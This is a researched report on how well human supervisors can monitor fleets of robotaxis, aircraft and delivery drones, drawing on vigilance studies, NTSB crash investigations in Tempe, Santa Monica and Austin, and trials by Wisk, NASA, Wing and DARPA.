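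A 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues combined 18 experiments on different degrees of automation. More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but it also reduced situation awareness and made people perform worse when the automation failed. This harm was most likely when the automation selected actions as well as analysing information. A system that recommends one action and waits for approval already selects actions, so keeping a human in the loop does not by itself avoid the problem.

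This trade-off may be weaker among experts. In 2020 Jamieson and Skraaning reported that they did not find it among licensed operators in realistic simulators of nuclear power plant control rooms. These operators had years of training and worked in crews, unlike many participants in the earlier experiments. Among remote supervisors, a drone pilot may have comparable training, but a newly hired robotaxi assistant probably does not.

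### Whether laboratory tasks exaggerate the decline

Peter Hancock argued in 2013 that typical laboratory displays produce the vigilance decrement by boring people and taking away their sense of control, and that operators with better displays and more meaningful work might not show it. Wohleber et al. (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, contrast this with the view of Joel Warm and colleagues that better displays cannot solve the problem because automation itself turns active controllers into monitors. Wohleber et al. note that military drone missions are often monotonous, and that a 2005 drone study by Warm's group found a decrement.

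Laboratory tasks differ from real supervision in ways that could bias the results in either direction. Participants have little training and are not responsible for anyone's life, which could make them less attentive than professionals. But they expect signals to appear, usually many times an hour, and most experiments end within two hours. Some researchers have made false alarms more common or asked for a confidence rating after every event, because this makes sensitivity easier to measure. Both changes make the task less like a quiet shift, in which an operator may have no reason to press anything for hours.

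Most vigilance experiments also remove the distractions that people would use to relieve boredom. In *Boredom, Technology, and Attention*, undergraduates typically turned to their smartphones during boring activities. A more realistic test of remote supervision would therefore last for hours and let participants keep their phones.

### Four hours with four vehicles

*Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control* (Hart, 2010) describes an experiment at MIT in which three participants at a time sat in a mock control room for four hours. Each supervised a separate simulated mission with four uncrewed vehicles. They had to find hidden targets, keep track of them and approve attacks on hostile ones. The vehicles planned their own routes, and the software prompted participants to review the plan every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. There were only four targets, and one became detectable each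 hour.

Participants could use the internet on a second screen, read, eat, talk to one another and look at their phones. They received $125, and the best performer could win a $250 gift card. Of the 39 people who took part, 30 provided complete data. Researchers used video recordings to classify how each person spent the time:

| State | Mean share of time |
|---|---|
| Attending only to the mission screen | 34% |
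| Looking at the mission screen while doing something else | 22% |
| Distracted, not attending to the mission | 44% |

The mission required less than 2% of a participant's time, but participants spent about 11% of their time on it on average, because they gave themselves extra work such as ordering more searches and revising plans. The group that had to review plans every 10 minutes was no busier overall than the group that had to review them every 30 minutes. Undivided attention declined from hour to hour, then levelled off in the second half. One participant slept for nearly half an hour.

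People who interacted more with the system found and destroyed targets more effectively, but their interventions interrupted the automatic planner, so the vehicles tracked known targets less well. Giving bored supervisors additional controls might therefore keep them alert but make the automation perform worse.

Participants who spent more time attending only to the mission tended to perform better, but the correlation was fairly weak (0.37) and just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The winner, a 19-year-old student who did not play video games, attended only to the mission 75% of the time. The runner-up spent much of the session in a political debate with another participant, but looked back at the mission about 42 times an hour.

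Mastracchio, Cummings and colleagues (2013), in *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, report that the second-best performer scored only 1% lower than the best despite being distracted about a third of the time. Four of the top five performers were distracted more than a third of the time. They concluded that people can manage distraction by switching their attention back to the task often enough.

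How often a supervisor needs to check the screen depends on the task. The runner-up looked back about once every 86 seconds, which was enough because the targets moved slowly and stayed available for a long time. A supervisor who checked a robotaxi only that often would miss most street hazards. Reaction times to the system's prompts generally fell during the four hours, even as undivided attention declined. A prompt can draw a distracted person back to the screen, so a fast response does not show that the person would have noticed a problem without the prompt.

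Hart compared the results with those of an earlier ten-minute experiment that kept people much busier. The best and worst scores both came from the four-hour experiment, in which more than a third of participants destroyed every hostile target and five destroyed none. This variation, which an average would hide, matters to a company that needs every supervisor on every shift to reach a minimum standard. Six of the eight best performers had military experience, compared with 43% of all participants, and participants who often played video games were worse at destroying targets. However, the experiment was too small to show which kinds of people suit the job.

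### The crash in Tempe

The Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows that supervision can fail even when the supervisor is on board and has only one car to watch. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo was driving itself at about 45 mph when a pedestrian pushed a bicycle across the road in front of it. The operator was supposed to watch the road, keep hands close to the steering wheel and a foot above the brake, and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the final seconds before the crash from the car's data and an interior camera. The timeline below comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

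| Seconds before impact | Car | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down towards a phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle" and predicts no collision | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Detects an object partly in its lane and plans to steer around it | Still looking down |
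| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency but holds back braking for one second | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Starts to steer |

The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph and killed her. Its software discarded the record of an object's previous movements whenever it reclassified the object, so it did not detect that she was crossing the road. Uber had programmed the one-second pause to prevent unnecessary hard braking and to give the operator time to take over, but the car gave no alert when the pause began. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. In Volvo's simulations, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

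The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and begin to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. But the operator's phone was streaming a video for the whole trip. The operator looked down towards the phone for 34% of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads. One look, on an earlier pass along the same road, lasted 26.5 seconds.

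Earlier in the trip, about 19 minutes before the crash, the car alerted the operator that its automated driving was disengaging, and the operator took control three seconds later. The operator could therefore respond quickly to an alert, but failed to notice the later problem without a timely alert. This matches the pattern in the MIT experiment.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and described it as a typical effect of automation complacency. The operator had completed the route 73 times in automated mode, and Uber's test cars had driven it about 50,000 times. The crash is weaker evidence for the vigilance decrement, because the phone was already streaming when the trip began, so the operator did not start out attentive and gradually lose concentration. The operator also chose to watch a video, whereas most laboratory studies examine unintended lapses.

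Uber could have done more to keep its operators attentive. Its cameras recorded them, but supervisors rarely reviewed the footage. About five months before the crash, the company had also cut the operators in each car from two to one. The NTSB concluded that this increased the remaining operator's workload and removed a safeguard, since a second person could have noticed the hazard or reminded the first to watch the road.

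The NTSB also noted that people are worse at detecting automation failures when the automation rarely fails, so improving the software can prevent fewer crashes than a company expects. In a hypothetical example, a car makes 100 dangerous errors in a million hours and its supervisor catches 80, leaving 20. An update halves the errors to 50, but the supervisor now trusts the car more and catches only half of them, leaving 25. After each major improvement, a company should therefore measure again how often supervisors catch errors.

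### Rare failures in a large fleet

Moving from one car to many changes both how often failures occur and how likely the supervisor is to be watching when they do. Suppose each car needs an unprompted intervention once in 1,000 hours of driving, meaning that it makes a dangerous mistake without asking for help. If failures are independent, the supervisor can expect the following:

| Cars | Average time between failures | Chance of a failure in an eight-hour shift | Attention per car, if equal |
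|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 hours | 0.8% | 100% |
| 3 | 333 hours | 2.4% | 33% |
| 10 | 100 hours | 7.7% | 10% |
| 40 | 25 hours | 27% | 2.5% |

A supervisor of three cars would meet a failure about once in 42 shifts, and a supervisor of 40 about once in three shifts, or every 25 hours. The more frequent failures should make supervising the larger fleet less monotonous and remind its supervisor that the cars are fallible. But they would still be rare, and people missed many of Mackworth's signals, which came 600 times as often.

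A larger fleet may not give the supervisor more experience of catching failures. Suppose each car fails once every 1,000 hours on average, and the supervisor looks at one car at a time, dividing their attention equally. In 1,000 hours, three cars produce about three failures, and the supervisor is looking at the right car for one of them on average. Forty cars produce about 40 failures, but the supervisor is still looking at the right car for only one on average.

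Some of those 39 might still be visible when the supervisor gets to the right car. Looking at each of 40 cars for five seconds takes 200 seconds. A supervisor checking delivery drones at the same rate could therefore catch one that drifts slowly off its route for ten minutes, provided that each look is long enough to recognise the problem. If the supervisor has only four seconds to act, as in Tempe, they will usually be looking at another car the whole time, so staying perfectly alert would make little difference.

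Requests for help also keep supervisors busy. If each car makes one 30-second request per hour, a supervisor of three cars has 90 seconds of work per hour, or 2.5% of the time, similar to what the MIT mission required. A supervisor of 40 cars has 20 minutes of work per hour, which should make boredom less of a problem. But during those 20 minutes, the supervisor is helping cars that have already stopped or asked for advice, one at a time, and cannot watch the others closely.

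Answering requests may also lead the supervisor to rely on the cars to report their own problems. At these rates, each car makes 1,000 requests for every failure it does not report, regardless of how many cars the supervisor has. A supervisor who has answered 1,000 requests since the last unreported failure has good reason to wait for the next request instead of scanning the other cars. This habit would save effort on almost every shift, but it would leave the supervisor unprepared for a car that makes a dangerous mistake without requesting help.

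## From alert to intervention: understanding, deciding and answering

Noticing an alert is only the start of a supervisor's work. The supervisor then has to find out what is happening, choose a response and send it, and the machine has to carry it out. All of this must finish before the harm occurs:

detection + reorientation + decision + communication + manoeuvre < time until harm

Detection lasts until the supervisor notices the problem or opens the machine's request. Reorientation means working out where the machine is, what it is doing and why it needs help. Communication is the transmission delay in both directions.

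### A blocked lane and a running child

The table applies this budget to a car that has stopped behind a delivery truck and to a car travelling at 17 mph when a child runs into the road. For the stopped car, it uses the 70-second mean wait for an assistant who is busy 70% of the time. The figures for the moving car rest on the generous assumption that the supervisor is already watching that car's video and responds within 2 seconds.

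| Step | Stopped behind a truck | Child runs into the road |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 70 s | 0 s |
| Reorientation and decision | 30 s | 2 s |
| Communication both ways | 0.3 s | 0.3 s |
| Manoeuvre | 10 s to drive around | 1.1 s to brake |
| Total | about 110 s | about 3.4 s |
| Time until harm | usually minutes | about 1 s |

The stopped car can wait for an answer, although an ambulance behind it would leave less time. In the child's case, the response takes more than three times as long as the supervisor has.

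A crash in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026 shows how little time there can be to intervene. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a Waymo car with nobody inside was travelling at 17 mph near a school when a nine-year-old ran out between two vehicles in a queue. The car braked but hit her, and she reported minor injuries. Waymo said the car was travelling below 6 mph when it hit her, in a statement quoted in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026). According to the company's own model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

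These speeds allow a rough estimate of what a remote driver could have done. With firm braking, the car must have started to slow about 3.6 m before the impact, and Waymo's hypothetical driver would have started about 1.3 m before it. At 17 mph, the car would travel another 2.3 m during a 300 ms round trip, which is typical of Waymo's American centres, so the same attentive person at a remote desk would have hit the child at full speed. The actual remote assistant, in Michigan, became involved only after the crash, calling 911 and later directing the car to the kerb.

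Some problems fall between these two cases. If a car at 30 mph detects confusing roadworks 200 m ahead, it will reach them in 15 seconds, too soon for an assistant who needs 30 seconds to answer. At 10 mph it would have 45 seconds. Requesting help earlier also gains time, but *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) cites a warning that drivers can mistake very early requests for false alarms.

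Operators have the most time to reorient when the car stops before they take over. Experts interviewed for *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) described a procedure in which the car notifies the operator while already carrying out a minimal risk manoeuvre. The operator connects and assesses the scene, but takes over only once the car is in a safe state. The car must also approve the type of control the operator chooses.

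### Switching from one car to another

A driver who looks up from a phone still knows which road the car is on and roughly how fast it is going, but a remote supervisor who opens a request may know neither. Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021), in *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators*, describe the supervisor as building situation awareness from scratch. The supervisor has to establish which lane the car is in, what has stopped it, how other road users are moving and what the car will do next. They also have to disregard what they remember about the previous car, since its blocked lane may have been on the other side of the road.

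Experiments on ordinary driving suggest how long people take to understand a traffic scene. In one that Mutzenich and colleagues cite, people who watched videos of a three-lane road needed 7 to 20 seconds to reproduce the cars' positions and 20 seconds or more to judge their relative speeds. In other experiments, drivers took about 8 seconds to notice developing hazards and about 12 seconds to feel safe enough to take control of a simulated car.

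The five-second looks at 40 cars described earlier may therefore be too short. Checking all 40 would take more than five minutes at eight seconds per car, and more than 13 minutes at 20 seconds per car.

Switching also affects the quality of the work. In the roadworks experiment by Colley and colleagues, the cars' average deviation from the middle of the lane was 17% larger with two simultaneous requests than with one, and 34% larger with three. Participants could keep a second car's video open beside the one they were guiding, and spent over a quarter of their viewing time on it when several cars needed help. They hardly looked at the list of waiting requests. The experiment cannot separate the effect of switching from that of hurrying, because participants had the same two minutes however many cars were waiting.

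A clear explanation from the machine can save more time than a faster network. In field trials of semi-autonomous vehicles by Scholtz and colleagues, remote operators needed about 29 seconds to understand the situation when the vehicle reported that its planned route had failed, and 162 seconds on average when it gave no cause. The trials took place on varied terrain more than 20 years ago, and Nickerson and Skiena (2005) point out in *Attention and Communication* that better displays might shorten such times. An incorrect explanation, however, sends the operator looking in the wrong place.

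### Measured response times

Researchers usually measure takeover time for a driver already in the car from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate input. Liang and colleagues count steering by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way as deliberate input. They summarise two large collections of such times, one from real cars run by four manufacturers. *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* reports a simulator experiment. Claims Journal's *Secondary Tasks Delay Takeover Time in Automated Vehicles* (2017) describes another, in which Eriksson and Stanton asked drivers to take over when nothing was urgent.

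Far fewer measurements exist for remote assistants. In *Interaction Methods for Teleoperation*, Nick, Käppler and Deml showed participants video recordings of six situations in which a car had requested help. The participants labelled the obstacle, drew a path around it or set points for the car to follow. The researchers timed them from accepting each request to sending the answer.

| Who responded | Sample | Time |
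|---|---|---|
| Drivers in real cars | 1,143 takeovers | mean 1.1 s |
| Drivers in published experiments | 520 cases | mean 2.7 s |
| Drivers in a simulator | 30 people | mean 3.1 s |
| Drivers in a simulator, no urgency | 26 people | 1.9 to 25.7 s |
| Remote assistants | 18 people | means of 28 to 36 s |
| Remote operators, cause given | field trials | about 29 s |
| Remote operators, no cause given | field trials | 162 s |

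The roughly tenfold gap between drivers and remote assistants is partly due to measuring their response times to different points. A driver who has touched the brake may still be working out what to do, whereas the remote assistants had finished answering. But the remote times leave out any wait before the assistant accepted the request. Nick and colleagues' participants also had only one car to help at a time and knew that the next request would arrive within eight seconds. They became faster during the session, though, so trained staff might do better.

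Averages also don't show the slowest responses, which matter most for safety. Liang and colleagues note that a minority of drivers take much longer than the mean, so a time budget based on the mean would be too short for them. Among the remote assistants who set points, the mean was 36 seconds and the standard deviation 15, so a company allowing for two standard deviations above the mean would need to plan for 66 seconds.

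British Standards Institution guidelines nevertheless expect a remote operator to have the same situation awareness and response time as a safety driver taking manual control, according to Mutzenich and colleagues. An operator who continuously watches one car might come close to this, but these measurements give no reason to think that an operator who has just been helping another car could do so.

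### Relying on the machine's account

A supervisor who has only seconds to understand a new scene has good reason to start from the machine's description of it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion, or the way a system frames its question, despite evidence against it.

In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, Bogg and Birrell (2026) asked 24 people to watch videos representing three, five, seven or nine self-driving cars, spot any that were stuck and assign them to another operator. Participants intervened 92% of the time when a car's text message asked for help, and left the car alone 94% of the time when it did not. It makes sense to follow accurate messages, so this agreement is not necessarily bias.

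More worryingly, an amber border meant to draw attention to possible problems apparently reassured participants instead. The border of a car's video normally turned amber after the car had been stationary for ten seconds, which meant that the car had stopped, but probably only temporarily. When the researchers withheld the amber border, participants intervened more often, both in stops designed to require help and in harmless ones. The stops without the amber border always came last in a car's video, so practice or fatigue may explain part of the difference.

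### The school bus in Austin

On 12 January 2026, shortly before 8 a.m., a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. The road has two lanes in each direction and no central barrier, so state law required traffic on both sides to stop. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of what followed:

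1. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the bus.
2. Three other vehicles passed the bus in the lane beside it.
3. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another vehicle passed the bus, in the lane next to the Waymo car.
5. A remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and the vehicle behind it followed.

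Nobody was hurt. The weather was clear, and it was daylight.

In Austin, the car had already correctly stopped and could have stayed there safely until the bus moved off. Unlike in Santa Monica, the time available was therefore not obviously too short, but consulting a person made the outcome worse.

The wording of the question may have contributed. It combines two questions, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are active. "No" is correct for a city bus and for a school bus with its lights off. An assistant who cannot see the lights clearly might also choose "no" if there is no "unsure" button. The car receives the same answer in every case. The question also leaves out the children and whether driving on would be legal. To answer "What should the car do here?", the assistant would have to consider both.

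An assistant can answer a narrow question quickly and leave the driving to the car. Nick and colleagues found that labelling an obstacle as free, static or moving was less demanding than drawing a path, although it was not significantly faster. A company could keep the narrow question and still show the assistant what the car will do after each answer.

The reason the assistant answered "No" is unknown. The assistant might have thought the signals were off because four vehicles had driven past, but this is speculation. Distance seems an unlikely cause, because the assistant was in the United States and the bus was standing still. Markey's office has asked whether the assistant held an American driving licence, a concern because Waymo requires only a local licence from its overseas staff.

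The NTSB is still investigating the incident and has not determined a probable cause. The safety researcher Phil Koopman wrote in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that a final report would probably take 12 to 24 months, so early 2027 at the soonest. The agency has since added an incident from 25 March to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*.

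The assistant's answer cannot explain all the violations in Austin, where the school district had documented 23 by late January. Waymo attributed earlier ones to software. According to the *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, a car that had stopped for a school bus could classify itself as being in the way and drive on. Waymo finished updating its cars in November 2025. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that a year later the regulator opened an inquiry into whether that fix was adequate, because most of the incidents had occurred after it.

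### Whether a car can reject bad advice

The companies told Markey's office, with varying firmness, that their cars reject unsafe advice. Zoox wrote that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". Waymo wrote only that its software can reject suggestions "if it deems it appropriate", and in Austin the software did not reject the wrong answer.

A car can check some kinds of advice much more easily than others. If a remote assistant draws a path through a parked van, the car's sensors detect the van and the software can reject the path. But if the software has asked a person to identify something because its own evidence was unclear, that evidence is a poor basis for rejecting the answer.

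The software could still give its own evidence some weight. Suppose it estimates a 50% probability that the bus's signals are active, and assistants answer such questions correctly 95% of the time. If the assistant answers "no", the probability falls to 5%. If the software had started at 90%, the probability would still be 32%. If passing a school bus with active signals is 100 times as bad as waiting unnecessarily, the car should go only when the probability is below about 1%, so it should wait in both cases.

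A second "no" from another assistant would lower the 50% estimate to about 0.3%, but only if the two people make mistakes independently. That is unlikely if they see the same picture and answer the same question.

Passing the bus was illegal, and it could have been dangerous even if the car would have braked for any child it detected, as Waymo might argue. The company made a similar point about the earlier violations, noting that its sensors remained fully functional and that no collisions occurred. But a child can step out from behind a bus with very little warning. In Santa Monica, the car braked at once but still hit a child who had stepped out from between two vehicles.

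One wrong answer also does not show how often assistants are wrong. All seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often their assistants intervene, so nobody outside the companies can calculate an error rate.

### Silence as consent

The assistant in Austin had to answer before the car moved. But under a veto window, the machine proceeds if nobody answers in time, as the weapons did after 30 seconds at the highest level of automation in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment. Silence can then mean that the supervisor agreed, was still deciding, was busy with another machine or had left the desk.

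The queueing model used earlier, again with requests that take 30 seconds on average, gives an idea of how often a busy supervisor would miss the window. Suppose the supervisor also needs 8 seconds to notice a hazard after opening a scene. The chance that the countdown ends first is:

P = ρ × e^(−(1 − ρ)(T − 8) / 30)

Here ρ is the supervisor's utilisation and T is the length of the window in seconds.

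| Veto window | Busy 50% of the time | Busy 70% | Busy 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 48% | 69% | 89% |
| 30 s | 35% | 56% | 84% |
| 2 min | 8% | 23% | 62% |

With a ten-second veto window and a supervisor who is busy 70% of the time, more than two-thirds of the machine's plans would go ahead before anyone had looked at them properly. Handling vetoes before other requests would help, but not if several countdowns ran at once. A company can measure the problem by recording when the supervisor opened each scene.

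Nickerson and Skiena noticed a related irony in proposals to have machines make more decisions themselves when their operator is overloaded. The situations that overload an operator are often the complicated ones in which human judgement is most useful. A veto window unintentionally has the same effect, because the machine decides more by itself as the supervisor gets busier. As an alternative, they describe vehicles that pull over before a difficult stretch of road if the operator is attending to another vehicle, and wait there until the operator responds.

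A supervisor's response is harder to predict when they are uncertain than when they are busy. If the supervisor has a veto, the machine proceeds while they hesitate, but people do not always prefer to do nothing. In Bogg and Birrell's experiment, participants were more likely to intervene the longer a car stood still (correlation 0.83), whether or not it needed help. More than half of all unnecessary interventions happened while a passenger was getting in or out.

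Those participants lost nothing by intervening, since another operator would have dealt with the car. A supervisor with a long queue might hesitate more. The urge to get a stopped machine moving could also be harmful when it should stay where it is, as in Austin.

Bogg and Birrell suggest that cars send a reassuring message when all is well and no message when they are unsure, so that people look more closely at doubtful cases. This relies on the supervisor noticing that a message is missing from one of perhaps nine videos. A missing message could also mean the link has failed.

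### Responsibility without effective control

An employer can make one person responsible for 40 cars in a job description, but whether that person can prevent harm depends on the time available, the information on the screen and what the controls can do. In Tempe, the operator had two to four seconds, a clear view of the road and a brake pedal, so their responsibility largely matched their ability to prevent harm. In Santa Monica, even an attentive remote supervisor could not have acted in time.

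Lawmakers can define the supervisor's job so that a person can do it. A draft German law of 2021 called for a "technical supervisor" who can enable or disable particular manoeuvres from a control centre. One person can reasonably do this for several cars if each car stops and waits for the decision. If the law also expected that person to prevent sudden collisions, they would be accountable for crashes they could not prevent.

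In Austin, the assistant appears to have had enough time, and a "yes" would presumably have kept the car where it was. The assistant therefore bears more responsibility than in Santa Monica. But Waymo decided how to word the question, what the screen showed and what the car would do after a "no". Retraining or replacing the assistant would not change the question. Koopman notes that the NTSB may address recommendations about a single accident to the manufacturer, the fleet operator and the regulator, though none is obliged to follow them.

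## Aircraft and drones: what simulations and field trials show

In tests with aircraft and drones, one person has supervised from three to more than 100 machines. The smallest numbers come from tests of air taxis meant to carry passengers through controlled airspace, and the largest from tests of small drones and robots that can take orders as a group. Most tests studied very few supervisors, and none ran long enough to show how often accidents would happen in service.

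### One supervisor and three air taxis

Wisk (2026) announced on 15 July that it had completed a simulation with NASA in which one supervisor on the ground managed three autonomous aircraft. Ground staff at Wisk, a Boeing subsidiary, will be unable to fly its air taxi by hand. Engineers connected Wisk's laboratory in Mountain View, California, to a full-scale airport simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center. The journalist Paul Brinkmann reported that, over four days, simulated aircraft flew between Moffett Federal Airfield and San Martin Airport, about 65 km apart. They followed set routes under instrument flight rules, so the supervisor had to deal with air traffic controllers for each aircraft. NASA supplied live controllers, who used their existing tools and procedures while also handling conventional traffic.

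Wisk and NASA wrote the scenarios together and included routine flights and emergencies. Annie Cheng, a programme manager at Wisk, told Brinkmann that an emergency might mean abandoning an approach and landing at another airport. She said the trial also covered one supervisor facing more than one emergency at once.

The researchers measured how quickly supervisors answered controllers, how long tasks were delayed, situation awareness and workload. They measured workload with the NASA Task Load Index and the Bedford scale, on which pilots rate their spare mental capacity. Wisk's announcement gives no results for any of these measures and omits the number of supervisors who took part. The company also declined to tell Brinkmann how many flights it had simulated. No paper with the results seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

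Wisk nevertheless says the trial substantiates the feasibility of a 1:3 ratio, and Brinkmann's article reports the company's position that one person can safely manage three aircraft. AVweb's *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft* reports only that the simulation evaluated whether one supervisor could do so, which is all an outsider can conclude without the results.

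Even excellent results would not show that the ratio is safe enough for passengers. If supervisors had handled 300 simulated flights without a serious error, the true rate could still be as high as one per 100 flights, at 95% confidence. A short simulation is better for finding procedures that clearly don't work.

Wisk also has a strong commercial interest in whether one supervisor can oversee three aircraft. According to AIN's *Wisk Tests 1:3 Supervisor Ratio for Autonomous eVTOL Aircraft Flight*, the company considers this ratio essential to making air taxis affordable. It has not said when it might test the ratio in real flight.

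### NASA's research on larger numbers

Researchers at NASA's Langley Research Center have been more cautious. With the Florida Institute of Technology, they flew five small drones at once, each with its own supervisor, and then ran simulations in which one person monitored several. As Aerospace America reported in January 2026, operators consistently said they could not monitor multiple vehicles at once and would need automation for the routine parts of a flight. The team also made static mock-ups of a screen with ten vehicles. Operators worried about how much information it contained, and the researchers concluded that going from four vehicles to ten "would fundamentally change the task" and probably require a new interface.

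The published comments on ten vehicles in this work are opinions about still pictures, and nobody measured how performance changed between four and ten. The work is nonetheless known for setting a limit of four. A consultant who attended the presentation said the researchers had firmly indicated that more than four aircraft would be problematic, and Brinkmann later cited the work as finding that more than four could overwhelm one person. Michael Politowicz, one of the researchers, told Aerospace America that the number depends on what the operator has to do and that the results may not apply to every type of drone operation.

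NASA researchers Sadler and Brandt cite a 2018 study in which controlling several drones considerably increased workload and reduced situation awareness and efficiency. They add that the number of drones one pilot can manage depends largely on the task load and on how much the automation does. NASA's first displays for avoiding other aircraft were designed for pilots controlling one drone each, so a pilot controlling several would need different displays.

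NASA also helps lead a group of officials, companies and academics who study m:N operations, in which a team shares the aircraft. At the m:N Working Group's (2025) meeting at Langley, Politowicz described how the centre handles faults. If one aircraft becomes "unhealthy", operators hand it over so that one person can concentrate on it while another looks after the healthy ones. The handover helps only if the new person has enough time to work out what is happening.

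Somebody also has to be free to receive the aircraft. If six supervisors have three aircraft each and a seventh is in reserve, the real ratio is 7:18, or about 1:2.6. However, Andrew Hately of Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, told the meeting that some drone operations had become more confused after going from one operator to two, because the roles were less clearly defined.

### Seventy-six delivery drones

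Much higher numbers come from drone delivery. The theory behind them draws partly on A26, the FAA-funded ASSURE project whose 2022 review found no field studies with missions like those that operators plan. A standard program for predicting workload, IMPRINT Pro, adds the same amount for every extra drone. Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024), in *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, used insights from A26 and from a military swarm project to replace this with a curve that flattens:

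w = a(1 + r ln n)

Here w is the workload of monitoring n drones, a is the workload of monitoring one, and r sets how fast w grows with n. The researchers reasoned that people can scan a screen full of drones without examining each one separately. With r at 0.5, the value they chose, going from 30 drones to 76 raises the predicted workload by 17%. If each drone added the same amount of workload, the increase would be about 150%.

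The Oregon State University researchers then tested pilots from Wing, the delivery company owned by Google's parent Alphabet. Seven pilots took part, but the simulator had the wrong settings for one, which left six. Each supervised simulated deliveries around Dallas for an hour with about 30 drones in the air, then for another hour later that day with an average of 76. The drones flew their own routes while the pilot watched for crewed aircraft and bad weather, and could pause the whole system.

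Each hour followed the same sequence. After ten quiet minutes, a crewed aircraft approached the delivery area. After another quiet period, two crewed aircraft approached, and in the last ten minutes the wind became too strong or the clouds too low to fly. The pilot had to attend to the crewed aircraft but didn't need to pause operations for them, and had to stop operations when the weather turned bad.

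The researchers estimated the pilots' workload from heart rate, eye movements, speech and muscle activity, on a scale where 60 or more counts as overload. Even with the flatter curve, IMPRINT Pro had predicted averages of 78 with the smaller number of drones and 92 with the larger. The pilots' estimated workload generally stayed in the normal range and did not differ significantly between the two numbers of drones.

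The eye-tracking data suggest that this was because the pilots were mainly supervising the airspace, which contained the same kinds of hazard whether 30 drones were flying or 76. They spent 57% of their recorded viewing time on the display of crewed aircraft, 19% on Wing's own display of its drones and 4% on the weather. Their main decision, whether to pause everything, also stayed the same regardless of the number of drones.

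A study of six people is too small to support Adams and colleagues' claim that their results "debunk" the theory that adding drones harms a pilot's performance. All six had the larger number of drones in their second session, so practice could have hidden any harm. The average also combines about 90 drones in the first week of testing with about 62 in the second, a difference the researchers could not explain.

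The test of awareness was also lenient. For two of its three questions, pilots had to say whether they expected the system's status to change soon, and the right answer was nearly always "no". For the third, they had to identify the crewed aircraft behaving most erratically, and any aircraft on the display counted as correct if none posed a threat. More importantly, none of the planned events was a drone fault, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well a supervisor can rescue one drone while 75 others keep flying.

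The pilots often took some time to notice the weather update, which appeared as a changed line of text, even though most knew roughly when to expect it. A few had still not paused the system by the last awareness question, nearly six minutes after the update. Such a delay matters more with a large fleet, because missing one update exposes every drone in the area to the bad weather.

According to the m:N Working Group, Adams reported that awareness fell when two crewed aircraft approached, even though estimated workload was at its lowest. The adapted model had predicted that this would be the most demanding part of the hour.

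Oregon State University's *Drones for disaster response* describes an experiment in which certified pilots successfully supervised four simulated aircraft, even in complex situations. The pilots did worse when they had to avoid other aircraft, especially if two entered the airspace at the same time from distant places. Where hazards appear may therefore matter as much as how many drones are flying.

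### One commander and a swarm of 100 robots

The best-known evidence for very high ratios comes from a military exercise at Fort Campbell, a US Army base, in November 2021. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer "Yes!" to the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the exercise in a mock town. A commander in a virtual-reality headset sent small drones and wheeled robots to search buildings for coded markers representing people, bombs and intelligence, and to deal with the threats. On the main test days the swarm included 81 to 93 real vehicles, plus 30 to 125 simulated ones.

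Two people took turns as commander over the 12 shifts with workload data. Four of those shifts used only simulated vehicles because of rain. Both commanders had worked on the project since 2017 and had helped develop the system, so their results show what experts on the system could do.

The researchers estimated each commander's workload every five seconds. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377, or about 3%, reached the threshold for overload. These estimates came from eight of the 12 shifts, and the longest continuous period at or above the threshold lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds.

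That spell of overload came on 17 November, when the mobile network that connected the vehicles kept failing and the team had to restart the system repeatedly. The commander was trying to get 30 simulated vehicles to accept commands after one of these restarts, and the overload had little to do with the number of robots.

Later in the same shift, the commander launched real drones in gusts of up to 28 mph. Drones of an older model began falling almost immediately, probably because of the wind. The commander's display was not receiving the vehicles' positions, which took about four minutes to fix, and the commander started recalling that model about six minutes after the launch. A swarm can lose several cheap drones in that time and continue its mission, but the same delay with passenger aircraft could kill many people.

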